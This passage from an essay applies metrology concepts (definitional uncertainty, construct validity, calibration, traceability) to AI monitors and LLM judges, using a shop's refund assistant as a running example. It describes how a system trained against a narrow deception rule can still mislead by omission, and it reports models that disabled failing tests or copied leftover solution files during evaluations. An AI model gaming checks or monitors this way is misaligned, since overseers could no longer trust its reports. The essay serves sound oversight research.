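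In January 2026, JCGM decided to put the draft to a vote. It agreed to consider editorial comments before publication but to hold substantive technical ones for a later edition, so the scope of "measurement" is unlikely to change in this one. JCGM had not published the new edition by early December 2026, so the 2012 edition still stands. *JCGM-WG2:VIM* (2026), a notice from the International Bureau of Weights and Measures (BIPM), lists the working group's next meeting for 7 to 11 December. The full committee meets on 22 January 2027.

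Developers of oversight signals make a small mistake if they say "measured" where a metrologist would say "examined", but a much larger one if they measure or examine without defining "deceptive". The five tests from the previous section apply to examinations too. For instance, Bilson and colleagues express the uncertainty of a classification by giving each category a probability.

### Vagueness that a better monitor can't remove

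Definitional uncertainty hardly mattered for the cook's flour, but JCGM describes it as the practical minimum uncertainty for any measurement of a given measurand. More transcripts or a better monitor won't reduce it. Only a more detailed definition can reduce it, and changing the definition changes the measurand.

This minimum varies greatly from one property to another. For example, a shop uses an assistant to handle refunds. Rule 4 of its written instructions forbids it from telling a customer that a refund has gone out before the payment system confirms it. In one transcript, the assistant writes "Your refund is on its way" at 10:02, and the confirmation arrives at 10:04.

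It is easy to tell from the two timestamps whether the assistant *broke written rule 4*. Some cases will be awkward, such as "your refund should be on its way", but the shop can add a sentence to the rule to cover them.

It is less clear whether the reply was *harmful*. The customer got the money, so perhaps nobody lost anything. But if the payment had failed, the customer might have spent money they didn't have, and people differ on whether a risk that came to nothing counts as harm. They may also differ on whether harm to the shop counts, or on how small a harm is too small to count.

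*Helpful* is even vaguer. The customer wanted reassurance and got it, but the shop wanted its assistant to be careful. Helpfulness also comes in degrees, and one reply can be quicker and kinder than another but less accurate. To rank them, someone has to decide how much speed, kindness and accuracy each count. Perrier (2025) raises the same difficulty in *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* about attributes such as alignment and robustness, which overlap and lack agreed definitions.

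*Intended to deceive* has a different problem. Its ordinary meaning is quite clear, namely trying to make someone believe what the speaker thinks is false. If a human clerk had written the message, we would know what to ask, though the clerk might not answer honestly. With a language model, people disagree about how to define "thinking" something is false, or "trying". Even if they agreed on definitions, the transcript might not contain enough information to tell a lie from a mistake, though better evidence would reduce that uncertainty.

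One way to estimate definitional uncertainty is to count the same transcripts under the strictest and loosest definitions that informed people would accept. In an invented set of 1,000 transcripts, 12 might break rule 4 on the strict definition and 15 on the loose one, a range of 1.2% to 1.5%. For "harmful", the counts might be 8 and 60, a range of 0.8% to 6%. The margin in a reported harmful share of "2.3%, give or take 0.2" would then be far too narrow, however many transcripts the developer had read.

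A developer can sometimes compare two AI systems even when the measured rate of harm for each varies widely with the definition. If a second system has 4 harmful transcripts on the strict reading and 30 on the loose one, it has half as many as the first on both, and probably on most readings in between. The developer can report that comparison with some confidence without knowing the rate for either system. If the order of the two systems depends on the reading, the developer should say so, because the choice of definition then determines which system appears less harmful.

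### Construct validity

Psychologists have long had this problem because nobody can define anxiety or intelligence by pointing to a standard specimen. They call such a property a *construct*, and *construct validity* is the degree to which a score reflects it. In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955), Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl proposed to define a construct by its place in a network of expected relations to other constructs and to observable things. If a questionnaire measures anxiety, its scores should rise before an exam and fall after successful treatment. Each prediction that comes true supports both the questionnaire and the theory behind it.

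A developer could test a deception monitor by predicting when it will flag replies. If the flags reflect deception, they should become more frequent when the AI system has something to gain from a false report, and less frequent when it can admit failure without penalty. They shouldn't become more frequent just because the replies are longer or more formal. These tests are good and easy to run, but a failed prediction is hard to interpret. The monitor may be poor, or the AI system may not deceive people under the conditions where a human would. When an anxiety test fails a prediction, psychologists can use a century of research on anxiety to decide between such explanations. Researchers know much less about when and why language models deceive.

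Denny Borsboom, Gideon Mellenbergh and Jaap van Heerden considered the network approach a mistake. In *The Concept of Validity* (2004), they argued that a test validly measures an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the test's results. Correlations are at most evidence of validity. Their causal condition is close to the object-relatedness that Mari and colleagues require of any measurement.

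The realist view is more demanding, and for oversight signals its first condition may be the harder one to meet. Rule-breaking clearly exists, because the rule and the log exist. Measuring intent to deceive requires that something in the model plays the role of an intention and helps to produce the false statement. That may be true, and researchers can look for it. Helpfulness, however, is probably not a single attribute that causes anything. It looks more like a summary of accuracy, speed, tone and other things people value, much as socio-economic status summarises income and education. If so, a helpfulness score can be a useful index, but on the realist view it is not a measurement.

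Abigail Jacobs and Hanna Wallach brought these ideas to computer science in *Measurement and Fairness* (2021), where they separate a construct from its *operationalisation*, the procedure that turns it into numbers. They also set out several checks, for example that a score should agree with other measures of the same construct and shouldn't correlate too closely with unrelated ones. Wallach and colleagues extended this work in *Evaluating Generative AI Systems Is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* (2025). They distinguish the broad concept, with all the meanings people give it, from a *systematised* concept, which is an explicit definition for the purpose at hand. The measurement instrument comes next, followed by its results for particular cases.

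Developers are tempted to prompt a monitor to flag deception when they have only a broad idea of what they mean by it. The definition is then whatever the monitor happens to apply. If a colleague objects to a flag, neither the developer nor the colleague can tell whether the monitor made a mistake or they have different ideas of deception. A written definition lets them discuss whether the definition is right separately from whether the monitor applied it correctly.

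Yu and colleagues find another problem in safety benchmarks, which they call a proxy-of-a-proxy structure. Developers first use a set of test prompts to stand in for an abstract idea such as safety, and then use a score to stand in for what happens on those prompts. Either step can go wrong separately. Of the 210 benchmarks that Yu and colleagues coded by hand, only 79 had definitions or proxies explicitly based on an established framework, a regulation or a societal standard. They treat their counts as indications of a trend.

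They suggest bringing such scores closer to real use by multiplying the share of harmful prompts that a model doesn't refuse by the share of real conversations that contain such requests. Claude 3 Haiku, an older model, refused 97.8% of prompts about self-harm and 95.1% of those about hate or toxicity, so it failed to refuse about twice as often on hate or toxicity. Requests involving hate or toxicity were also nearly three times as common in a collection of real conversations, which makes the estimate for them about six times the one for self-harm.

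The new figure describes something people have more reason to care about. Yu and colleagues call it a "calibrated frequency", but that term is too strong by a metrologist's standards. The figure depends on the assumptions that real users phrase their requests as the test's designers did and that every answer other than a refusal does harm, and nobody has compared it with known cases of harm.

### When competent people disagree

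Experts sometimes disagree about a transcript because some of them were tired, skipped a line or misread the instructions, and the remedy is to ask them again. Sometimes they lack a fact, such as whether a refund arrived, and will agree once they have it. Disagreements that remain after everyone has read carefully and knows the same facts usually reflect the definition of what the signal measures, or the values that people bring to it.

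Yu and colleagues had a language model grade replies in their mental-health benchmark and compared its grades with an expert's on 30 items. The grades matched exactly on 77% of the items and differed mainly where the expert inferred a meaning beyond the explicit wording. Many of those cases might be settled by better instructions that specified how much a grader should infer. Until then, the model and the expert may be grading slightly different properties, even if both are careful.

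Adding instructions helps less when the raters have different values. Part of Lora Aroyo and colleagues' DICES dataset (2023) consists of 350 chatbot conversations, each rated for safety by more than a hundred people. The dataset includes the individual ratings and the raters' demographics, so that researchers can study where groups differ. Most datasets have a few raters per item and keep only the majority's answer. Yu and colleagues argue that when demographic groups systematically disagree about the harm in the same scenario, the disagreement shows whose values a benchmark favours, and researchers shouldn't treat it as noise.

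A majority vote hides disagreement among raters. If 60 out of 100 people call a reply harmful, it gets the same label as a reply that all 100 called harmful. A classifier can then learn to reproduce the majority label every time and appear perfect. A developer who kept the votes could define the measurand as the share of adults in a given country who would call the reply harmful after reading a one-page guide. That share is a real quantity, which the developer can estimate by asking a random sample of those adults. But it reflects what people think about harm, and they may be wrong about what a reply will lead to. Someone also has to choose the country and write the guide.

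### Settling the matter by decree

Writing down a definition and counting the cases that meet it might quickly fix these problems. For example, a transcript could count as deceptive if the AI system makes a statement that contradicts a log entry it had already read. Two people with the log will nearly always agree on whether a transcript meets this definition, a monitor can learn the rule, and companies that adopt the same definition can compare their results.

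It is legitimate to define a quantity by the procedure that measures it. By convention, for example, a fuel's octane number is the result of a specified test. The number is useful because engineers have separately established that fuels with a high octane number resist knocking, the premature burning that damages engines.

For deception the second part is often missing. Imagine 1,000 transcripts in which a careful panel would find 40 cases of deception in the ordinary sense. The log rule flags 30 transcripts. Of these, 20 are among the panel's 40 and 10 are honest misreadings of the log. In the panel's other 20 cases, the AI system made no false statement but misled the user by leaving something out. The developer reports a rate of 3%, with very little definitional uncertainty.

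The developer then trains the system until it hardly ever contradicts the log on purpose. In the next 1,000 transcripts, the log rule flags only the 10 honest misreadings, and the reported rate drops to 1%. But in the 20 cases where the old version would have made a false statement, the new one leaves out the awkward fact, so the panel would still find 40 cases of deception. The measurement is as precise as before and correctly shows that contradictions of the log have become rarer, but its name misleads anyone who takes the drop to mean that deception has fallen.

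A developer can reduce this risk by calling the figure "contradictions of the log" and by having people read a random sample of transcripts, including unflagged ones, for deception in the broader sense. If the figure stops matching what the readers find, the developer has to revise the definition and recount the old transcripts before comparing them with the new ones. This work is slow and brings back some of the judgment that the definition was meant to remove. The shop can skip most of it for rule 4 if it only wants to know whether its assistant follows the rule.

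## Two meanings of calibration

The shop now knows what counts as breaking rule 4 and needs a monitor to find transcripts that break it. Suppose a vendor offers one that scores each transcript between 0 and 1 and calls it "well calibrated". A metrologist would expect that someone has compared the scores with transcripts of known status and can turn a new score into a result. A machine-learning engineer would expect that about 80% of the transcripts scoring 0.8 break the rule. A monitor can meet either expectation without meeting the other.

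### From known values to new results

The cook's calibration had two steps. The first related known weights to readings, and the second used that relation to convert a new reading to a mass. JCGM (2012) warns in a note that people often mistake the first step for the whole calibration. A developer who publishes a monitor's error rates on a test set but then quotes the raw flag rate has done only the first step.

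Another JCGM note distinguishes calibration from adjustment and verification. A cook who turns a screw until the scale's display reads 500 has adjusted the scale, and one who checks that it is never more than 15 g out has verified it. Neither has calibrated it, because neither has produced a table for converting readings. Engineers who rewrite a monitor's prompt after it misses a few cases are also making an adjustment. They need a new calibration afterwards, because changing the prompt makes the monitor a different instrument.

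An article in Instrumentation & Measurement Magazine describes calibration as the process that turns a sensor into a measuring instrument, by relating public values to local indications. In a glass thermometer, the public value is the temperature in degrees, which everybody uses, and the local indication is the height of the liquid, which means something only for that thermometer. Monitor scores are confusing because they already look like public values. A score of 0.8 looks like a probability, which people know how to interpret, but until somebody has checked that it is one, it is only a local indication.

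The cook's table also contains a small theory that the same weight always produces the same reading under the stated conditions. *Calibration* (Tal, 2017) extends the model-based view of measurement to calibration. Metrologists build a model of the whole measurement process and test its predictions. They report the ranges of values that make such models predict well and agree with one another.

This reading suits monitors. If a monitor catches 80% of breaches in short transcripts and 50% in long ones, a test set with two thirds of its breaches in short transcripts would give a single figure of 70%. That figure would mislead the shop in a week of long complaints. A model that includes length would predict the flags better. Tal also denies that calibration strictly needs measurement standards, though they help to keep large networks of procedures consistent. A developer without certified reference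 cases could still make progress by modelling several monitors and human readers together, although an error they all share might go unnoticed.

### When 0.8 means 80%

Probabilistic calibration is a relation between scores and frequencies. If S is the score and Y is 1 for a transcript that breaks the rule and 0 otherwise, it requires, for every score s that occurs,

P(Y = 1 | S = s) = s

For a language-model judge, the score is usually its confidence in its own verdict, and Y is 1 when the verdict is correct. In *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, Afrin and Shihab (2026) stress that whether a judge meets the calibration requirement depends on the distribution of cases, not on the judge alone.

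The most common summary is the *expected calibration error*, or ECE. An engineer sorts the cases into bins by score, often ten of equal width, and takes the gap in each bin between the average score and the share of positive cases. The ECE is the average gap, weighted by the number of cases n_b in each bin out of N overall:

ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) × |share positive in bin b − average score in bin b|

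Suppose 900 of 1,000 transcripts score about 0.05 and 3% of them break the rule, while the other 100 score about 0.9 and 60% of them do. The gaps are 0.02 and 0.30, so the ECE is 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.30 = 0.048. The ECE is low even though the high scores overstate the rate of violations by 30 percentage points, which matters if the shop acts only on high scores. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) addresses this weakness of the ECE in its comparison of models that screen for unsafe content. It adds an overconfident error rate, the share of all examples that a model gets wrong with more than 90% confidence. Qwen3Guard, one of the strongest classifiers in the comparison, did markedly worse on both measures than LLaDA-Guard, a less conventional model.

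The *Brier score* needs no bins. It is the average squared distance between the score and what turned out to be true:

Brier = (1/N) × Σ_i (s_i − y_i)²

A transcript that scores 0.9 contributes a squared error of 0.01 to the Brier score if it breaks the rule and 0.81 if it doesn't. Lower is better for both the Brier score and the ECE. According to *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026), the main difference is that the ECE captures only calibration, whereas the Brier score also penalises a failure to separate positive cases from negative ones. An engineer therefore can't tell from a poor Brier score which of the two faults to fix. The ECE changes with the choice of bins. Neither measure can detect a mistake in the labels, because both treat y as the truth.

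### A monitor that knows nothing and one that exaggerates

Suppose 30 of 1,000 transcripts break rule 4. Monitor A gives every transcript a score of 0.03. Monitor B gives 1.0 to the 30 that break the rule and 0.5 to the other 970. The table also includes the AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen transcript that breaks the rule scores higher than a randomly chosen one that doesn't, with ties counting as half.

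| | Monitor A | Monitor B | Monitor B with a calibration curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0 | 0.485 | 0 |
| Brier score | 0.029 | 0.243 | 0 |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Monitor A has perfect probabilistic calibration, but it gives every transcript the same low probability, so its scores can't distinguish breaches from other transcripts. Monitor B separates the breaches perfectly but greatly overstates the risk in the other transcripts, so its scores add up to 515 expected breaches. Even the Brier score favours A, because breaches are rare and a constant low probability is usually close to the outcome.

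The shop can fix B with a two-line table that converts 0.5 to 0 and 1.0 to 1. No table can fix A, because A gives only one reading. Afrin and Shihab prove that a strictly increasing correction doesn't change the AUROC. Good ranking is therefore not evidence that the probabilities are right, and such a correction can't improve the ranking.

A's estimate of the overall rate, 3%, is correct, but the transcripts have no effect on it. If the assistant starts breaking the rule in 6% of transcripts, A will still return 0.03. A fails as an instrument for the same reason as the clairvoyant physicist's dial.

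Real systems are less extreme, but they can also be well calibrated and still detect harm poorly. *Safety-Flag* (2026), a benchmark for content moderation, compared dedicated guard models with general-purpose language models. The guard models had a lower average expected calibration error (0.13 against 0.205) and raised fewer false alarms. Yet two of them, Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma, missed 34.5% and 50.2% of the harmful items, partly because the benchmark included kinds of harm that they were not documented to cover.

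Monitor B also shows how the two meanings of calibration overlap. Engineers who fit a curve to labelled cases and then use it to convert new scores are following the cook's two steps, and the raw scores don't need to be probabilities. Engineers often leave out the uncertainty of the labels and the curve, and the conditions under which the curve holds. Even a good curve describes groups of cases, so two models with equally good probabilistic calibration can give the same transcript very different scores.

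### The same flag at different base rates

The condition people most easily forget is the *base rate*, the share of cases that are positive. A monitor with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.98 flags 80% of breaches and 2% of innocent transcripts. If 10% of 10,000 transcripts are breaches, it flags 800 of the 1,000 breaches and 180 of the 9,000 innocent transcripts, so about 82% of its flags (800 of 980) are correct.

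Now let the assistant improve until only 1% of transcripts are breaches. The monitor flags 80 of the 100 breaches and 198 of the 9,900 innocent transcripts, so a flag is right 80 times out of 278, or about 29%. At a base rate of 0.1% it would be right about 4% of the time. In general, for base rate p,

P(breach | flag) = sensitivity × p / (sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p))

If the vendor had attached a confidence of 0.82 to every flag, it would have been correct at first and badly wrong after the improvement, even though nobody changed the monitor. OpenAI's estimate of 81% precision for its deception monitor similarly depends on the mix of conversations in the test set.

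If only the share of breaches has changed, and the breaches and innocent transcripts each look as they did before, we can keep the monitor's sensitivity and specificity and recompute everything else, because neither rate depends on the share of breaches. In this example, a flag multiplies the odds of a breach by 0.80/0.02, or 40, whatever the base rate. Odds of 1 to 9 become 40 to 9, and odds of 1 to 99 become 40 to 99.

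Afrin and Shihab tested a correction that relies on this assumption and estimates the new base rate from unlabelled scores. In simulated data where only the base rate changed, it lowered the Brier score from 0.233 to 0.214, and a version given the true base rates reached 0.173. When they moved judges between real tasks, such as from mathematics to summarising, the same correction made the Brier score 0.023 worse on average than no correction, and did harm in 49% of the moves. The new tasks evidently differed from the old ones in more than the share of correct answers. Rule-breaking may well change in more than frequency too, because an assistant that breaks a rule less often may also break it less obviously.

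### Overconfident judges

LLM judges often express far more confidence than their accuracy supports. *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Tian, Han and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 models on JudgeBench, 350 pairs of responses in which one is objectively correct and the other subtly wrong. It measured the models' confidence by asking them for a number, by running each comparison ten times and counting how often the winning answer came up, and by reading the probability the model assigned to the answer "A" or "B".

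When the models stated their confidence as a number, GPT-4o was right on about 50% of the pairs and had an ECE of 0.39. Mistral-Nemo was right on 20%, with an ECE of 0.74. The best performers, Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-R1-0528, were right on about 77% and had ECEs of about 0.12. GPT-4o's ECE rose to 0.47 when Tian and colleagues took its confidence from the ten runs instead, presumably because it often repeated the same wrong verdict.

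JudgeBench is deliberately hard, so confident models look worse on it than they would on easy comparisons. These models are also now old. Afrin and Shihab found some sign that stronger judges start from better probabilities. The Brier score averaged 0.414 for eight small judges and 0.299 for four somewhat larger ones, and it was 0.232 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. They call the trend suggestive because they tested only one frontier model.

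### Repairing the confidence

The simplest repairs adjust the scores without changing the judge. *Temperature scaling* converts a score to log-odds, divides by a constant T and converts back. With T = 2, a score of 0.95 becomes about 0.81 and 0.05 becomes about 0.19, while 0.5 does not change. *Platt scaling* multiplies the log-odds by one constant and adds another, so it can also shift all the scores up or down. Engineers fit the constants to a set of labelled cases.

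Afrin and Shihab's main experiment tested whether a correction fitted on one task works on another. It covered 13 judges, eight kinds of task and 1,176 transfers between tasks. Among the 448 transfers in the primary set, Platt scaling made the Brier score worse in 34% of cases when fitted on the old task, but in only 12% when fitted on 16 labelled examples from the new task. For temperature scaling the figures were 13% and 9%, so local labels still helped, but much less. With only 24 test items per task, the individual results are noisy and only the averages deserve much weight.

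Some local labels seem unavoidable. Afrin and Shihab construct a case with two tasks, in each of which half the answers score 0.25 and half score 0.75. On the first task, the scores match the actual accuracy, so the calibration error is 0. On the second, they are reversed: 75% of the low-scoring answers are correct and only 25% of the high-scoring ones, so the calibration error is 0.5. Because overall accuracy is 50% on both tasks and the scores have the same distribution, nobody could discover the reversal without checking some answers.

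Recalibrating scores can also worsen the decisions based on them. In one test, Afrin and Shihab accepted every answer that scored at least 0.5. After Platt scaling fitted on other tasks, the share of answers accepted fell from 74% to 37%, and the average loss per decision rose from 0.507 to 0.728, where declining to decide counts as a loss of 0.5. Anyone who recalibrates the scores also has to reconsider the threshold.

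In *Calibrating LLM Judges*, Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues (2025) estimated a judge's confidence from its internal activations. They trained a linear probe on the activations at the last token, the final piece of text the judge processes, to predict whether its verdict was correct, using the Brier score as the training objective. The training data came from a collection with about 10,200 pairs of responses ranked by people and 12,700 pairs with checkable answers. They tested the method on eight judges and compared it with the judges' stated confidence and with agreement among ten runs, which takes about ten times as much computing.

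On checkable tasks from the same collection, a judge based on Llama 70B had an ECE of 0.131 with stated confidence and 0.025 with the probe. On JudgeBench, which was not used in training, its ECE was 0.145 with stated confidence and 0.077 with the probe. But on RewardBench, an easier benchmark, the probe usually did worse than stated confidence. One 8-billion-parameter judge had an ECE of 0.007 with stated confidence and 0.190 with the probe. Radharapu and colleagues explain that the judges are right so often on RewardBench that their usually excessive confidence happens to match their accuracy, while the probe still gives conservative estimates.

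They consider this caution desirable where false positives do serious harm. That is reasonable for a judge that approves answers, but for a monitor that raises alarms, too little confidence in a flag can mean that nobody looks at it.

The probe separated right verdicts from wrong ones only modestly well. Its AUROC on JudgeBench ranged from 0.52 for the Llama 8B judge to 0.71 for a Qwen 32B judge, where 0.5 is chance. For Llama 8B, the ECE fell from 0.188 to 0.119, but the probe barely separated right verdicts from wrong ones, which makes it close to monitor A. The method also requires access to the judge's activations and a set of verdicts known to be right or wrong, and a new version of the judge may need a new probe.

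*Two Ways to De-Bias an LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) comes closest to what the cook did with the weights. The experiment learned to convert a judge's scores into reference scores using "anchors", which are replies that have both scores on a scale from 1 to 5. With 100 anchors, a straight-line correction matched a more flexible curve on the typical error per reply and reproduced the spread of scores better. With 1,500 anchors, the flexible curve did better on every measure. Both corrections kept the average score within 0.08 of the reference average, which is useful for comparing two systems' averages but doesn't mean that any single score is that accurate.

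### What the vendor should have told the shop

The shop learns almost nothing from a vendor's claim that a monitor is "well calibrated" unless the vendor also says what the score is a probability of. It could be the probability that a transcript breaks rule 4, that a labeller would say it does, or that the monitor's own verdict is correct. A good statistical fit can't show which of these it is, a point the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes about psychological questionnaires.

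The vendor also has to name the version of the monitor, the transcripts it was tested on and the share of them that were breaches. An ECE should come with evidence that the scores distinguish breaches from other transcripts, and with separate figures for the range of scores the shop will act on. The number of labelled cases matters too, since a gap of 0.05 in a bin of 20 transcripts could easily be chance.

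The shop could get most of this by doing the work itself. Suppose it runs the monitor on its October refund chats, and 150 score between 0.7 and 0.9. Staff check these against the payment log and find that 60 break rule 4, or 40%, with a sampling range of about 32% to 48%. They also check 400 randomly chosen transcripts that scored below 0.1 and find 2 breaches, or 0.5%, with a range of about 0.1% to 1.8%.

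A score of 0.8 clearly doesn't mean an 80% chance in this shop, so the vendor's claim is false there by the engineer's standard. But the shop now knows that, for refund chats like those in October, a score of about 0.8 means a chance of roughly 40%, give or take 8 points plus any errors by its staff, so it has calibrated the monitor for scores in that range, in the metrologist's sense.

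## Traceability: what stands at the end of the chain

The shop's figure of 40% is only as good as the staff who checked the 150 transcripts. If they misread rule 4, the shop has calibrated its monitor against a misreading. Somebody could check the staff's labels against those of a more careful reader, and then check that reader too, but the checking has to stop somewhere. According to an article in Quality Digest, the VIM's definition of traceability is clear about the chain of calibrations but does not specify what should be at the end of it.

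According to a note by JCGM, the reference at the end of the chain can be the definition of a unit as laboratories put it into practice, a measurement procedure, or a measurement standard, such as a certified weight. *What metrological traceability is and what it is not!* (Theodorsson, 2022) gives a similar list for laboratory medicine, including the certified value of a reference material.

### Two chains, link by link

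The cook's 500 g weight is traceable, through a calibration laboratory and a national metrology institute, to the definition of the kilogram. Since 2019 that definition has been based on a fixed value of the Planck constant, from quantum physics. The uncertainty grows at each step towards the kitchen, from a few thousandths of a gram for the laboratory's weights to a few hundredths for the cook's weight and about 3 g for the scale. Because most of the uncertainty comes from the scale, buying a better weight would waste money. JCGM advises that the effort put into tracing each input should be in proportion to its contribution to the result.

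The shop can build a similar chain for its monitor.

| Link | Kitchen scale | Monitor for rule 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Instrument in use | The scale | The deployed monitor |
| Working reference | A 500 g weight | A validation set of October chats with labels |
| Source of its values | A calibration laboratory | Staff, acting as annotators |
| Check on that source | A national institute | The manager who wrote rule 4 |
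| End of the chain | The definition of the kilogram | The text of rule 4 and the payment log |

So far the shop has used only the staff's labels. Suppose the manager now rereads 30 of the 60 chats that staff called breaches and 30 of the 90 that they cleared, without seeing the labels. The manager agrees about 27 of the breaches and finds one breach among the cleared chats. The share of breaches among chats scoring about 0.8 becomes

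0.40 × 27/30 + 0.60 × 1/30 = 0.38

The margin of error grows from about 8 points to about 9, because the estimate now also depends on two small samples of the manager's verdicts. The shop can report 38%, give or take 9 points, for rule 4 as its author reads it. To check the last link, it could give the manager the same chats again a month later, or ask a colleague to apply the written rule without help.

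JCGM also requires a date for the reference. If the shop amends rule 4 in November, the October labels were made under the old rule. JCGM warns that people also use the word "traceability" alone for other things, such as a record of where a document came from. A dataset's publisher may list every annotator and every revision of the guidelines, which is useful, but readers can't learn from that list how often the labels are wrong.

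### Five kinds of reference label

For some properties, a program can check the outcome. A payment log has timestamps, software tests pass or fail, and in a capture-the-flag exercise an AI agent succeeds by finding a hidden string in a practice system. Everyone who runs the program on the same record gets the same label, but the label can still be misleading. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng et al., 2026) describes a task whose instructions mentioned a file called encrypt.txt when the real file was encrypt.py, which caused four of ten attempts to fail. A keyword search found signs of faults in the test environment in 13% of one model's failed attempts and 40% of another's, although a more capable model could probably have worked around the faults.

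Programs can err in the model's favour too. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, 2026), a guide for outside evaluators, lists models that looked up answers online, disabled failing tests or found a solution file left in the environment. It also warns that deciding to automate grading can push evaluators towards properties that a machine can easily score.

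A tester can also *plant cases*. The shop could take 50 clean chats and insert a premature "your refund has gone out" into each. If the monitor flags 45, its sensitivity to those insertions is 90%. Chemists do much the same when they add a known amount of a substance to a sample and see how much their method finds. Planting is often the easiest way to get examples of something rare, and nobody has to judge the finished transcript. But the 90% applies only to breaches worded as the tester worded them, and planted cases can't be used to estimate how often real breaches occur. An AI system may also notice that the whole situation is artificial. In at least seven English runs, Seah and colleagues saw agents that appeared to know they were in a simulation. One made up an identity for a Social Security application while describing the task as an exercise.

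*Expert panels* can apply a policy to cases that no program can settle. For *IndicSafe* (2026), a safety benchmark in South Asian languages, 18 bilingual annotators labelled 3,000 outputs, and a senior reviewer settled the final labels. The benchmark's developers then compared these with labels from GPT-4o, using Cohen's kappa, which discounts the agreement that chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

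Kappa between GPT-4o's labels and the annotators' was 0.64, which would mean agreement on 82% of cases if chance alone produced 50%. Giving partial credit for near misses raised kappa only to 0.67, which is weak support for the developers' view that many of the differences are borderline cases. The annotators' guidelines also mirrored GPT-4o's instructions. This makes the comparison fair, but a flaw in the instructions would affect both sets of labels without changing kappa.

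Panels in different places may apply the same guide differently. Some of Seah and colleagues' annotators forced every case into pass or fail, while others readily answered "not applicable". The annotators also found it hard to agree on whether an agent may send personal data to a doctor without anonymising it. Singapore AISI's *Testing AI Agents for Data Leakage Risks in Realistic Tasks* (2026) describes a later exercise in which testers asked more factual questions, such as whether any email disclosed an API key (a password for software) rather than whether it disclosed anything "sensitive".

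A *majority vote* reduces the scatter between annotators. If five people are each right 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently, the majority is right 94% of the time. But if a certain kind of chat misleads most people, so that each is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right in only 32% of those chats, which is worse than asking one person. Voting gives a repeatable answer about what such annotators think, but it is a good reference for the truth only where most of them tend to be right.

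A *stronger model* can label every transcript and apply a long policy without tiring, but its labels also need to be checked against a reference. In Seah and colleagues' exercise, one language-model judge disagreed with human annotators on 15% to 36% of tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23% to 41%. One judge noted that an agent had started a harmful task but still recorded an "outright refusal". Both judges were usually more lenient than people, though both were stricter in Mandarin Chinese. A monitor calibrated against either judge would inherit these tendencies. The title of *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) suggests that judges also disagree with one another unevenly, in which case a single correction can't be relied on to bring them into line.

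The shop would do best to combine these, using the log for timestamps, the manager for doubtful wording, planted cases for rare phrasings, and a stronger model to find chats that deserve a second look. Whoever labels a chat shouldn't see the other labels beforehand. Seah and colleagues kept the judges' verdicts off the main annotation sheet for this reason.

### Fields that have no natural unit

Metrologists have long dealt with properties for which nature supplies no obvious unit. To find the hardness of steel on the Rockwell C scale, a machine presses a diamond cone into the metal with a small force, adds a larger one, and then takes the larger one off again. If h is the extra depth that remains, in millimetres, the hardness is

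HRC = 100 − h / 0.002

A depth of 0.08 mm gives a hardness of 60. National institutes keep reference machines and certify steel blocks with them, and factories use the blocks to check their own machines. The chain ends in an agreed procedure, which JCGM's note allows.

A comparable reference for "harmful reply" would be a published procedure that specifies who sits on a panel, what they read and how they vote, and that other organisations can repeat. If two panels followed it on the same transcripts and found 2% and 5% harmful, the procedure would need more work before anyone could trace other results to it.

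Laboratory medicine is closer to the oversight problem, because its tests often respond to mixtures of molecules that nobody has fully defined. EU law requires manufacturers to establish traceability for medical tests, and the standard ISO 17511 sets out how. The trade publisher MedDeviceGuide reports that most manufacturers have to decide what to do when there is no higher-order reference for the substance they want to measure. One solution is harmonisation, in which organisers send the same patient samples to the makers of different tests, agree on a target such as the average of all methods, and have each maker adjust to it. A patient then gets about the same number at two hospitals, though both numbers may be wrong by the same amount.

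These laboratories also learned that a processed control sample may react with a test differently from fresh blood, so two tests can agree on the control and disagree on patients' samples. Chemists call a reference material *commutable* if it behaves like the real samples across the methods in use. The shop can check its planted chats for the same fault. If two monitors catch equal shares of the planted breaches but very different shares of the real ones that staff have found, the planted chats don't represent real chats well.

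Producers can also certify a reference material for a category instead of a quantity. For example, a producer can certify that a powder comes from a certain plant species after following the plant from the field and testing its DNA. ISO's (2016) technical report on the traceability of reference materials deals with quantity values, so it is only a partial model for such cases. For oversight signals, the equivalent would be a set of transcripts, each with a certified status, the evidence for that status and a stated chance that the status is wrong. Developers could spoil the set by training monitors on it, which is why the network's guide recommends keeping test questions or answers private.

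### How anyone checked the first thermometer

All these references depend on something that people had to rely on before they could check it properly. Scientists faced this problem when they tried to choose a thermometer. They marked the level of the liquid in melting ice as 0 and in boiling water as 100, and divided the space between evenly. NYU's *Inventing Temperature*, a set of lecture notes on the philosopher Hasok Chang's book of that name, includes a comparison of three liquids under the same conditions:

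| Mercury | Alcohol | Water |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 25 | 22 | 5 |
| 50 | 44 | 26 |
| 75 | 70 | 57 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 |

At most one of these can be right between the fixed points. To find out which, if any, a scientist needs the law that relates the height of the liquid to temperature. Establishing that law requires recording heights at known temperatures, which takes a thermometer that already works. Chang calls this the problem of nomic measurement ("nomic" means "concerning a law"). Gas thermometers have the same problem. Mapping Ignorance's *How scientists made temperature measurable* explains that one seems to need a trustworthy thermometer to know that a gas expands in the ideal way.

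In the nineteenth century, the French experimenter Henri Victor Regnault found a way to evaluate types of thermometer without knowing the true temperature. He checked whether thermometers of the same type agreed with one another. Mercury thermometers made of different kinds of glass gave different readings at high temperatures, while air thermometers agreed well even when he changed the density of the air. If two mercury thermometers disagree, at least one is wrong, so Regnault had a reason to prefer air. A developer can test an AI judge the same way by changing the customer's name or the layout of a transcript. If the verdict changes, one of the two verdicts must be wrong.

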